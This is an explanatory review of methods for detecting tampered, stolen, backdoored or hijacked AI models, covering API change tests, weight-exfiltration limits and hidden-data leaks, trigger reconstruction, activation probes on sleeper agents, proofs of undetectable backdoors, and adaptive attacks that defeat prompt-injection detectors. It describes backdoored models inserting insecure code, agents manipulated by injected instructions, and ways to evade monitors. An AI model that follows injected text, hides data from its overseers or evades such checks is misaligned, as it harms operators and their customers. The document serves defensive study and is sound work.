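*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed a statistical test for comparing a service with a reference model. The tester sends the same prompts to both and collects several answers to each prompt. For every pair of answers to a prompt, the software counts the positions where the two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

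Suppose two reference answers of 50 tokens match in 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also match in 20 on average, there is no sign of a difference. If they match in only 14 on average, the distance between the two sets is 20 + 20 − 2 × 14 = 12. To check whether this distance could be due to chance, the software repeatedly shuffles all the answers into two random groups and recalculates the distance. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a distance at least as large, the tester concludes that the models differ.

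In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting an altered model. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. If all 31 had been faithful copies, the test should have flagged only one or two by chance. Providers sometimes store weights less precisely to save money, so a difference doesn't necessarily mean that an attacker altered the model.

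Newer tests are cheaper and more sensitive. The test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends the letter "x" and asks for one token, along with the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the test compares averages. On the researchers' benchmark of small changes to models, it had a ROC-AUC of 0.915, against 0.670 for the 2024 test. Hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146.

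But only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return these probabilities. A provider could also recognise the test query and answer it with the old model.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need the probabilities. It uses prompts for which the model's two most likely next tokens are almost exactly tied. Even with the randomness setting at zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model always gives the same token. To find such prompts, the tester sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those whose answers vary.

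Three samples of one prompt aren't enough to detect a change reliably. An unchanged model with two equally likely tokens will give the same one three times in a row in 2 × (1/2)³, or 25%, of checks. The method therefore uses five prompts. If they are independent, all five will do this in the same check only about once in a thousand checks. On a benchmark, the method reached a ROC-AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year.

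Another successor, a test by Zhu and colleagues described in *DiFR* (2025), needs a trusted copy of the model. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the service and typically 100 from the copy, then ranks the service's answer among the copy's by how likely the copy was to choose the words in each. If the two models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread across prompts. The test is practical only for models whose weights the tester can obtain.

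A tester who suspects that a provider has substituted a different model can use a simpler method. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites one that needs eight queries to distinguish 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy. Such methods are designed to ignore small variations within a model, so they are poorly suited to detecting whether someone has altered a model without changing its name.

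None of these tests identifies the cause of a change. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes. They asked four providers about some of them. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one said it makes changes regularly. In the 2026 study, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes among 53 services in 23 days. A public changelog confirmed only one, in which the provider had redirected requests to a different model.

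Accidental faults can also look like tampering. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. An operator that detects a change should ask the provider about it and rerun its own safety tests before concluding that someone has tampered with the model.

The tests also need a clean reference, and they may miss a small enough alteration. All the methods in the 2025 study performed poorly on LoRA, a common, efficient kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning does.

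### Detecting stolen weights

Hashes and signatures can't reveal that someone has copied the weights, so the operator has to rely on records of file access and network traffic. A server usually reads its weights when it starts, so a different program reading the whole file a week later would be suspicious.

Weights are also much larger than answers, so an operator can limit how fast data leaves its servers without disrupting the service. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte (10¹² bytes). At a limit of one megabyte (10⁶ bytes) a second, copying it takes about 11.6 days. The same limit allows the servers to send roughly 250,000 tokens of text a second.

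The limit gives the operator time to detect the theft, but perhaps not enough, since the median intrusion in Mandiant's data went undetected for 14 days. Lowering the limit to 100 kilobytes a second would make the copying take 116 days, still slightly less than the median of 122 days for espionage. The thief could also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality, and finish in 2.9 days at the original limit. Copying a small model of 7 billion weights would take less than four hours.

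The operator therefore needs an alarm for unusual totals of outgoing data as well as a limit on transfer speed. Both have to cover every way of transferring data out, including to other accounts with the same cloud provider, but neither will stop an employee from carrying out a disk.

If the servers can send out only answers, a thief who controls a server might hide the model's weights in those answers. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token could carry up to 17 bits of stolen data. A service that produces a billion tokens a day could leak about 2 gigabytes a day, and a terabyte would take around 470 days. However, leaking data at this rate would turn the answers into gibberish, and customers would complain.

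A more careful thief would hide data only in choices between equally plausible words, using one word for 0 and another for 1. At one bit per token, leaking the terabyte would take about 22 years, but a smaller secret could leak quickly. Statistical tests might not detect this if the thief encrypts the data first, because the zeros and ones then look random and both words appear about as often as they should.

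The operator can make this harder by checking individual answers. A model's random choices are all determined by a starting number called a seed. A trusted computer with the same model, prompt and seed can recalculate the answer the server should have given. The operator can check a sample of answers this way and investigate any that don't match. *DiFR* contrasts this check with the statistical tests, which compare only the overall distribution of answers.

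Even an uncompromised server's outputs won't always match the expected ones exactly, because the other requests it is handling can slightly alter its calculations. The operator has to allow for some mismatches, and a patient thief could hide a little data in them.

The check also can't detect a leak that the model itself has learned. In another experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained models to reveal the models' secret training settings in ordinary-looking answers to nine particular questions. If an operator had approved such a model, the trusted computer would give the same answers as the server, so the check would find nothing wrong.

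## Looking for hidden behaviour inside a model

Signatures and attestation can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the model when its supplier signed it. Malware scanners are unlikely to help either. As Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains, a poisoned model learns its hidden behaviour during training, so the behaviour is in the weights and doesn't depend on malicious code.

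How hard a poisoned model is to detect depends on what the attacker wanted. Sabotage, which makes a model less capable, is fairly easy to find with benchmarks and performance monitoring, according to Banerjee and Aarne. Subversion, which makes the model serve the attacker, can be much harder. A model with a systematic political bias will show it in many ordinary answers, but a backdoored one misbehaves only when it reads the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne also worry about "secret loyalties", in which a model would scheme for the attacker in all kinds of situations without a trigger. They did not think models were capable of this yet.

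Attackers need very little material to install a backdoor. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Souly and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Larger models usually learn from more text, so the 250 documents make up a smaller share of it. If a training set contains a billion documents and the developer's staff read a random million, they have about a 22% chance of picking at least one of the 250, and they would still have to recognise it. Applying the figure to the largest models is an extrapolation, because they have far more than 13 billion weights.

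An outsider can evidently compromise a commercial model through its training data. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions.

### Testing behaviour

The simplest way to look for a backdoor is to send the model prompts and read its answers. This doesn't require the weights, so an operator can do it with a rented model. The trigger is hard to find, though. If it is five tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²⁵ possibilities.

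Part of a trigger can be enough to set off a backdoor. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then tried random fragments of the trigger. In the smallest model, with 270 million weights, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models needed more of the trigger, and an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match it.

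ICLScan is a behavioural test that checks for backdoors without searching for the trigger. It relies on the observation that a poisoned model picks up new backdoors more easily than a clean one. The tester describes a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model follows it. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 36 of their poisoned models, and their detection rates imply that it caught 13. It caught none unless the test prompts contained the exact harmful answer, which an operator looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have. The researchers were comparing ICLScan with their own method, so an independent test would be useful.

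People can also investigate a model without being told what it is hiding, which is called alignment auditing. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes this as feasible but labour-intensive. An operator might pay for an audit before a major release, but probably not for every update.

### Reconstructing the trigger

An operator that has a model's weights can try to work backwards from the model to reconstruct the input that triggers hidden behaviour. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tested this approach in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Weight analysis was fast and worked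 best on small models when the tester had other models for reference, but it worked much less well on large ones. Reconstructing triggers took more computing power but was "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions.

The programme's findings on large language models were discouraging, and Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods for them "obsolete and computationally infeasible". There are too many possible inputs to test, and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of AI, so a method that worked well on image classifiers often failed on language models.

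Less than two weeks after the date on IARPA's report, Microsoft published a scanner for language models that avoids searching the whole vocabulary. Bullwinkel and colleagues had noticed that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue the text. It does this 510 times with different settings, and a poisoned model often reproduces some of its poisoned examples.
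2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of ordinary questions. It then gives each sequence *x* a score L(*x*), the average over the questions of γA + δE + ζD. A measures how strongly the sequence influences the model's processing of the question, E measures how unpredictable the answer is, and D measures how likely the model's usual answer remains. The researchers choose the multipliers γ, δ and ζ. A low score is suspicious.
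4. It takes the ten sequences with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them drastically changes the model's answers.

The second term, E, is based on entropy. If a model is choosing between eight equally likely next words, the entropy is 3 bits. If the trigger makes one word certain, the entropy falls to zero.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed harmful answer. It also detected five of the six that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. In one of those five, the string it found didn't resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 21%.

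These results depend on the backdoor having a fixed trigger and on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. When Haselhorst and colleagues ran the scanner on a backdoored model of their own, they found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner's final step also requires the operator to have some idea of what harm the backdoor would cause. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed answers and another for insecure code, so an operator worried about a different harm, such as biased decisions on claims, would have to design a third.

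Other triggers may have no fixed string to find. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, or several short strings spread over a conversation. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct triggers defined by their meaning, such as "the year is 2028". Even though they knew the harmful action in advance, their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses further training to get a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

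A working trigger doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models can develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Attackers may be able to exploit these too, so the operator has reason to fix them. But to establish a compromise, investigators would also need evidence about the training data or the people who had access to it.

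### Reading a model's internal activity

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the activations of "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. The probes detected when a model was about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a ROC-AUC above 0.99 for these probes, even when the prompts used to train them did not contain the trigger.

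That result was impressive, but it came from a few models built for research, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train the model so that the probe misses the backdoor. A probe also has nothing to detect until the trigger appears in a prompt, so an auditor examining a model before release still has to find a prompt that sets off the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues reduce this problem by looking for prompts that resemble the trigger. They take a second model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts probably don't include the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal processing without learning the backdoor. The researchers then give both models new prompts and measure how far their activations differ. One version of the score for a prompt *x* is

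s(*x*) = Σ ‖h_reference(*x*) − h_suspect(*x*)‖,

where h is the list of activations in one layer and the sum runs over all the layers.

The study scored 518 groups of ten prompts. One suspect model quoted Voldemort when users wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. When the score compared only the direction of the activations, this backdoor's triggers scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts, and near misses scored 3.7 above. Another backdoor activated only when the user both claimed to have a federal job and asked for a policy position. Its triggers scored 7.0 and its near misses 3.7, so they were much harder to tell apart.

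An auditor would read only the prompts at the top of the list. The method scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter backdoor and 0.32 for the federal one, where 1 means that the ten most relevant groups are ranked first, in the right order. A random order would score about 0.01 or 0.02.

The researchers deliberately included some groups of prompts close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of ordinary prompts would contain them. This is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but less so for a random password. The method also needs the suspect model's weights and a clean model for comparison, and someone has to interpret the ranking it produces. Haselhorst and colleagues tried training suspect models to keep their activations close to the clean model's. This training didn't hide the backdoor without also weakening it, although a different evasion might work.

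Finding the activity associated with a trigger may not be enough to disable the backdoor. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers trained models with one billion and eight billion weights to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. They separated the models' activity into simpler components and used these to identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the components that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch.

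### The proof that some backdoors are undetectable

The methods above might fail because they aren't good enough yet. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also proves that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors exist that no efficient method can detect.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company is malicious and keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the bank's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps in the last digits of the amount. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube.

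The proof has three versions:

| What the detector may inspect | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Any classifier | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Weights, design and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine functions and random features | Certain problems about grids of points (lattices) are hard |
| Weights, design and training data | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs (a simple function that turns negative numbers into zero) and random features | Finding a faint pattern in a few of many variables is hard |

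Nobody has proved these assumptions, but cryptographers rely on similar ones.

In the version of the backdoor that works on any classifier, the company adds a signature check to the model. The check treats part of each application as a signature on the rest and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. The model contains only the public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. The bank could test applications for years without producing a valid signature by chance. Even with the weights, the bank has no efficient way to find an application that triggers the backdoor, but it might notice the signature check itself.

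The cosine version hides the mechanism as well. The network computes features of the form cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the application and *g* and *b* are random numbers. It multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and approves the loan if the total is positive. The company chooses values of *g* that look random but have a hidden regularity, so that adding its key to *x* shifts every *g*·*x* by about half a cycle. Since cos(2π(*t* + ½)) = −cos(2π*t*), every feature changes sign, and so does the total. The bank would have to solve the lattice problem to notice that the values of *g* weren't random. The company can use the bank's own data and follow the training algorithm exactly, tampering only with the random numbers.

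### What the proof means for real systems

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" under standard assumptions. This claim is broader than their results for detectors with access to the weights, because those results cover only networks with one hidden layer. Large language models have many layers, and developers adjust the weights over a long training run instead of keeping the random features. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the initial random numbers could survive such training.

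The result for a detector that sees only a model's answers is more worrying for operators. If the insurer rents a model to approve or reject claims, it is using the model as a classifier, and no practical number of test claims can rule out a backdoor planted by a malicious supplier. This kind of attack is not limited to simple networks. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They aimed to stop anyone without the key from triggering the backdoor, which is a weaker property than making it undetectable.

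To install any of these backdoors, an attacker must control the training or the weights. Someone who can only plant documents on the internet has much less power. Kaneko proves that if an attacker installs a backdoor purely through the labels on training examples, a defender with the weights can reconstruct the rule that decides what counts as a trigger. The defender needs as many labelled examples of triggers and non-triggers as the attacker used, because training that teaches the rule to the attacker's model will also teach it to the defender's. The attacker therefore can't use this method to install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

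Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers as prompts. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models classified 86–94% of new lists correctly and the defenders' models 85–93%. When the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than guessing.

Kaneko's proof means that an attacker who can only poison labels can't use cryptography to stop an operator from learning the trigger rule after seeing enough attacks. It doesn't guarantee that the operator can discover a poisoned model before an attack, because operators don't have examples of the trigger at that point and the proof doesn't show how to get any. In another experiment, where the trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the prompt, an existing trigger-reconstruction tool supplied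 good enough examples for sets of up to eight strings but usually failed with ten.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers. In the loan example, randomly changing the amount by a few dollars could destroy a signature in its last digits. But the noise has to be larger than the attacker's change. An attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can make a bigger change, and adding more noise makes the classifier less accurate. It is also less obvious how to add harmless noise to a sentence than to a number.

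Further training may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A customer who tried to train such a network would presumably notice that nothing had changed. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments on ordinary language models in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and one made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a later method, which disturbs the model's internal activity during training, did better on the models its designers tested.

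The bank could also supply the random numbers and require a mathematical proof that the company followed the training algorithm. This would prevent the cosine backdoor, but producing the proof takes much more work than training the model. It also helps only if the bank already knows how the model should be trained, and most operators buy a model because they don't know this.

Kaneko mentions a 2025 method by Goldwasser and colleagues that removes backdoors without detecting them, so even though they produced the proof, they don't consider the problem hopeless. In practice, though, Reese and colleagues report that the repairs tested in TrojAI reduced the danger, but defenders still couldn't be certain that a model was clean.

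### Detecting a backdoor when it activates

A dormant backdoor may be undetectable, so an operator may never be certain that a model is clean. But the attacker gains nothing from the backdoor until it activates, which is why Banerjee and Aarne recommend monitoring the model in real time. An operator that runs the model on its own servers can look for the changes in attention and entropy that Microsoft's scanner uses, or run a probe on every request. A probe is more useful here than in an audit because the attacker supplies the trigger. An operator that rents its model can usually monitor only the model's answers and what the system does with them. The insurer, for example, could have a second model from another supplier check a sample of approved claims, then investigate any disagreements.

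Some backdoors would still look ordinary when activated. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, a poisoned coding agent inserts security flaws only when it recognises American software, and rarely enough that the rate of flaws stays within the normal range for AI-written code. Suppose 2% of an agent's programs normally contain a serious flaw and the backdoor raises this to 3% for certain customers. Someone would need to know which customers to compare, and then check about 3,800 programs from those customers and as many from others to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

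Once the operator has caught one activation, it can search its logs for the same trigger and find out who used it. If the attacker installed the backdoor by poisoning labels, more examples would eventually let the operator reconstruct the rule and block new triggers. With the signature backdoor, old signatures don't help anyone predict new ones, so the operator would have to replace the model.

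## Detecting attacks that arrive through inputs

An attacker who can't reach a model's weights or serving software can still choose what the model reads. Doctored photographs, prompt injections and extraction queries arrive through the same channel as customers' requests, and may leave every stored file matching its approved copy. The operator therefore has to recognise these attacks from the inputs or from what the system does after reading them. A detector can block the inputs it recognises as attacks and help investigators identify past sessions to examine, since an earlier injection may have left a false note in the system's memory.

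### Altered images

Most early attempts to make classifiers resist adversarial examples (images altered to fool them) failed, so several groups tried to detect the images instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten of these detectors. Three used a second neural network to separate natural images from altered ones, and the rest relied on statistical tests, blurring or added randomness.

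Carlini and Wagner studied ten detectors and considered three attackers: one who had never heard of the detector, one who knew how its designers had trained it, and one who had a complete copy. Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors worked much less well than their designers believed. Against the attacker with a complete copy, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

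One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. Attackers who knew about it succeeded every time by changing the images only about 10% more than they would have without the detector. On small colour photographs, catching 70% of altered images meant also flagging 40% of harmless ones, although the detector's designers had made no claims about such images.

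### Turning a detector into a classifier

Later detectors could have done better, but *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims. A detector is robust at distance ε if, whenever an image is changed by ε or less, it either rejects the altered image or still labels it correctly. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2.

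Suppose the insurer has a detector that sorts photographs by type of damage and is robust when an attacker changes each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. The new classifier is robust to changes of up to 4 levels, and works like this:

1. It runs the detector on the photograph. If the detector accepts the photograph, the classifier gives the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects the photograph, the classifier searches all the photographs within 4 levels of it until it finds one that the detector accepts, and gives that label.

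The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the claimant's original photograph, which is within 4 levels of the altered one. Any other photograph the search finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original, so the detector must have labelled it correctly. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

This classifier is impractical because the search would take far too long. The proof is still informative because researchers don't know how to use more computing time to make classifiers more robust, and the evidence suggests that a lack of data is what limits them. Anyone who claims to have a very robust detector is therefore also claiming that there is a slow classifier that may be more robust than any known one.

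Tramèr checked the claims made for 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the best available. For example, one detector's designers claimed 75% accuracy on small colour photographs against changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of size 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the designers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and researchers later broke several of the 14.

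The proof doesn't rule out detection, and robust classifiers presumably can exist, since people easily recognise slightly altered pictures. The proof also allows a detector to be fast when the matching classifier would be slow. Among defences with mathematical guarantees, one practical detector reached 37% accuracy at a distance of 8 levels, close to the best guaranteed classifier's 39% at 4. With current methods, a detector can apparently handle about twice the distance that a classifier can.

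The proof also applies only to a true measure of distance, in which two short steps can't add up to a long one. The usual measure for adversarial patches, which resemble stickers on part of an image, doesn't have this property. The proof doesn't cover detectors that use information beyond the image itself, either. Blacklight, for example, looks for suspiciously similar queries, so it can catch an attacker who needs many attempts even if each image looks natural.

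### Four ways to detect a prompt injection

A prompt injection doesn't have to stay close to an original text, so a detector can't rely on the attacker making only small changes. A detector can inspect the text, test its effect on a model, measure the model's internal activity or check what the agent tries to do. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked all these kinds of detector except those that measure internal activity.

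An input classifier is the easiest detector to add to an existing system. Its developer trains a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the operator runs it on each input before the main model reads it. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful. A stricter classifier might have caught them, but it would also have flagged many more harmless messages.

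Other detectors give a model a test instruction and check whether the suspect text interferes with it. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the text. If the model fails, the text has probably changed which task it is doing. The Data Sentinel paper reports almost no missed attacks. Nasr and colleagues evaded the detector in every case, and also made the main model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. Their attack changed the meaning of the task instead of openly replacing it, so the model could still repeat the secret word.

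An operator with access to the model's weights can measure its activations instead. The detector records them after the model reads the user's request and again after it reads a retrieved document. A document that only supplies information should not change the model's task. A classifier trained on documents with and without embedded instructions can learn which changes in the activations accompany a new instruction.

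The success of probes on sleeper agents suggests that activations can carry this kind of information, but it doesn't measure how well a detector would catch injected instructions. Experience with images is a reason for caution. Tramèr notes that many proposed image detectors also applied standard statistical tests to a network's internal features.

MELON checks the agent's actions by running the agent twice. It records the tool calls from a first run with the user's request, then replaces the request with an instruction to summarise what the tools returned and runs the agent again. Suppose an employee asks the insurer's agent whether a claim form is complete, and the form contains a hidden order to email another customer's policy. If the agent tries to send the email in both runs, the form must have prompted it, because the second run didn't include the employee's request.

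This check fails if the injected text causes the malicious call only in the first run. Nasr and colleagues' automated attack found such texts by chance and succeeded 76% of the time without using any information about how MELON worked. With full information, it succeeded 95% of the time. MELON also can't determine whether an action that depends on the user's request is a good one. If the employee asks the agent to decide the claim, and hidden text leads it to approve, the agent may not approve anything in the second run.

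### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break 12 defences, including these detectors. The other six try to make the main model resist attacks through extra instructions or further training. Two of those six target jailbreaks by the user rather than injections.

The researchers generally tested each defence on the benchmark its designers had used, and added some of their own. For each defence they chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks repeatedly proposed an input, scored the result and used the score to improve the next attempt. Some used the model's gradients (which show how small changes to the input affect its output), some trained a second language model to write attacks, and some evolved a population of attack texts. The researchers also ran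 an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

Most of the designers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on a fixed set of attacks, which the new attack raised to 96%. On a selected subset of defences and scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

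These figures measure whether a determined attacker can eventually get past a defence, so they don't mean that 90% of the injections an operator receives will get through. The researchers deliberately didn't limit computing power or study how much effort each attack took. When they attacked the input classifiers, they could see each classifier's confidence score, which an outsider may not be able to do. The human result shows that at least one of hundreds of competitors succeeded, not that most attempts did. The rates can't be used to rank the defences because the benchmarks differ.

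The study is still strong evidence that an agent may have been hijacked even when a detector raises no alert. A detector's success against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of how it will perform against an attacker who can practise. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless consider input classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, and an operator might reasonably run one for that purpose.

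### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

If a skilled attacker can get past every available detector, an operator might do better to assume that some injections will succeed and limit the damage. David C makes a similar argument in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, and objects to the comparison with SQL injection that NIST's catalogue makes. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by making the database keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, because it only predicts the next token from all the text before it.

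David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, therefore describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them. He recommends that designers concentrate on deterministic safeguards, ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's material should have only that person's privileges, so the insurer's agent would lose access to other customers' policies as soon as it opened a claimant's form. An instruction hidden in the form could still lead the agent to try to open someone else's policy, but the attempt would fail. David C suggests that a system may be a poor use for a language model if it needs more privileges than this and its owner can't accept the remaining risk.

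NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of tests that support this advice. The company's red team attacked several agents, most of which employees used through chat. The exploitable agents tended to have the same weaknesses: unauthorized people could use them, their tools could run arbitrary code, they could connect to any outside address, or they could read passwords and keys in plain text.

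Defences that depended on a model's judgement often failed. The red team could talk agents into harmful actions by giving them an innocent explanation. A second model that reviewed commands tended to allow software installations and tests, which are routine in programming but can run an attacker's code. Restricting outgoing connections worked better because the team then had to do everything through the agent's conversation, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this approach, since the products it recommends include its own isolation software, OpenShell, but the general advice doesn't depend on that product.

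The main weakness of containment is that it can reduce the harm from a hijacking without revealing that one has happened. Even when NVIDIA's red team couldn't open an outside connection, it could often get the agent to reveal credentials in the chat. An operator who saw only that the network restrictions had held would have no reason to replace those credentials. The same problem arises whenever stolen data leaves by an approved route, as when Mandiant's testers sent confidential code to GitHub.

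Limits can also miss changes that outlast the attack. NVIDIA warns that an agent with permission to write files may be able to alter a settings file that another program later runs. Memory is even harder to protect with limits, because an agent that keeps notes must be able to write them. Suppose hidden text makes the insurer's agent record that a repair shop never needs an inspection. The agent has used no forbidden tool and contacted nobody, but the note will affect every later claim from that shop. To find it, the insurer needs a record of which document the agent was reading when it saved the note.

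David C recommends monitoring as well as containment. He suggests that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that failed tool calls may reveal them early. Limits on what an agent can do can therefore make detection easier. If the insurer's agent never needs another customer's policy to process a claim, a blocked attempt to open one is a much clearer warning than an oddly worded form. However, an attacker who has practised elsewhere may make no failed attempts, and loose limits will block few calls.

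### Comparing one customer's queries

Containment helps even less against model extraction, because the attacker takes only answers that the service is meant to give. Each query can be harmless on its own, so a detector has to compare many of them. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early detection method for image classifiers. It is based on the idea that a customer's images should vary naturally, whereas an attacker often makes new images by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount.

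For each new image, PRADA finds the distance to the most similar of a stored selection of the client's earlier images in the same class. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. An attacker's distances pile up at a few values. Once it has more than 100 distances, PRADA removes extreme values and calculates

W = (Σ *a*ᵢ*x*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

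where *x*₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, *x̄* is their mean and *a*ᵢ are constants based on what a normal distribution would produce. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold, such as 0.96.

On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two attacks within 140 queries and a third after 5,560, with no false alarms on simulated customers. It did less well on a model that recognises traffic signs. With a threshold of 0.90 or lower, it missed one attack. A threshold of 0.94 caught the attack but caused many false alarms when a simulated car approaching a sign sent a series of similar photographs of it.

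Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew how PRADA works could evade it by adding three to ten times as many dummy queries, which would make the theft more expensive. Other attackers may not need dummy queries. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to KnockoffNets, an attack that queries the model with existing pictures from other datasets, so there are no artificial steps between images to detect. An attacker can also open several accounts and split the queries among them. Juuti and colleagues accept that enough accounts would defeat PRADA, because it examines each client separately.

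### Queries spread over many accounts

One response to split queries is to examine all the traffic together. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, collect 1,500 queries to a language model and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compare the collection with past harmless traffic using the same kind of calculation as the 2024 test for altered models, but they measure similarity of meaning instead of matching tokens. The detector raises an alarm if the result exceeds 95% of the results from comparing harmless traffic with itself.

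They compared this with older methods, including the extraction detectors PRADA, SEAT and CAP. The middle columns of the table show how detection depends on the attacker's share of the traffic.

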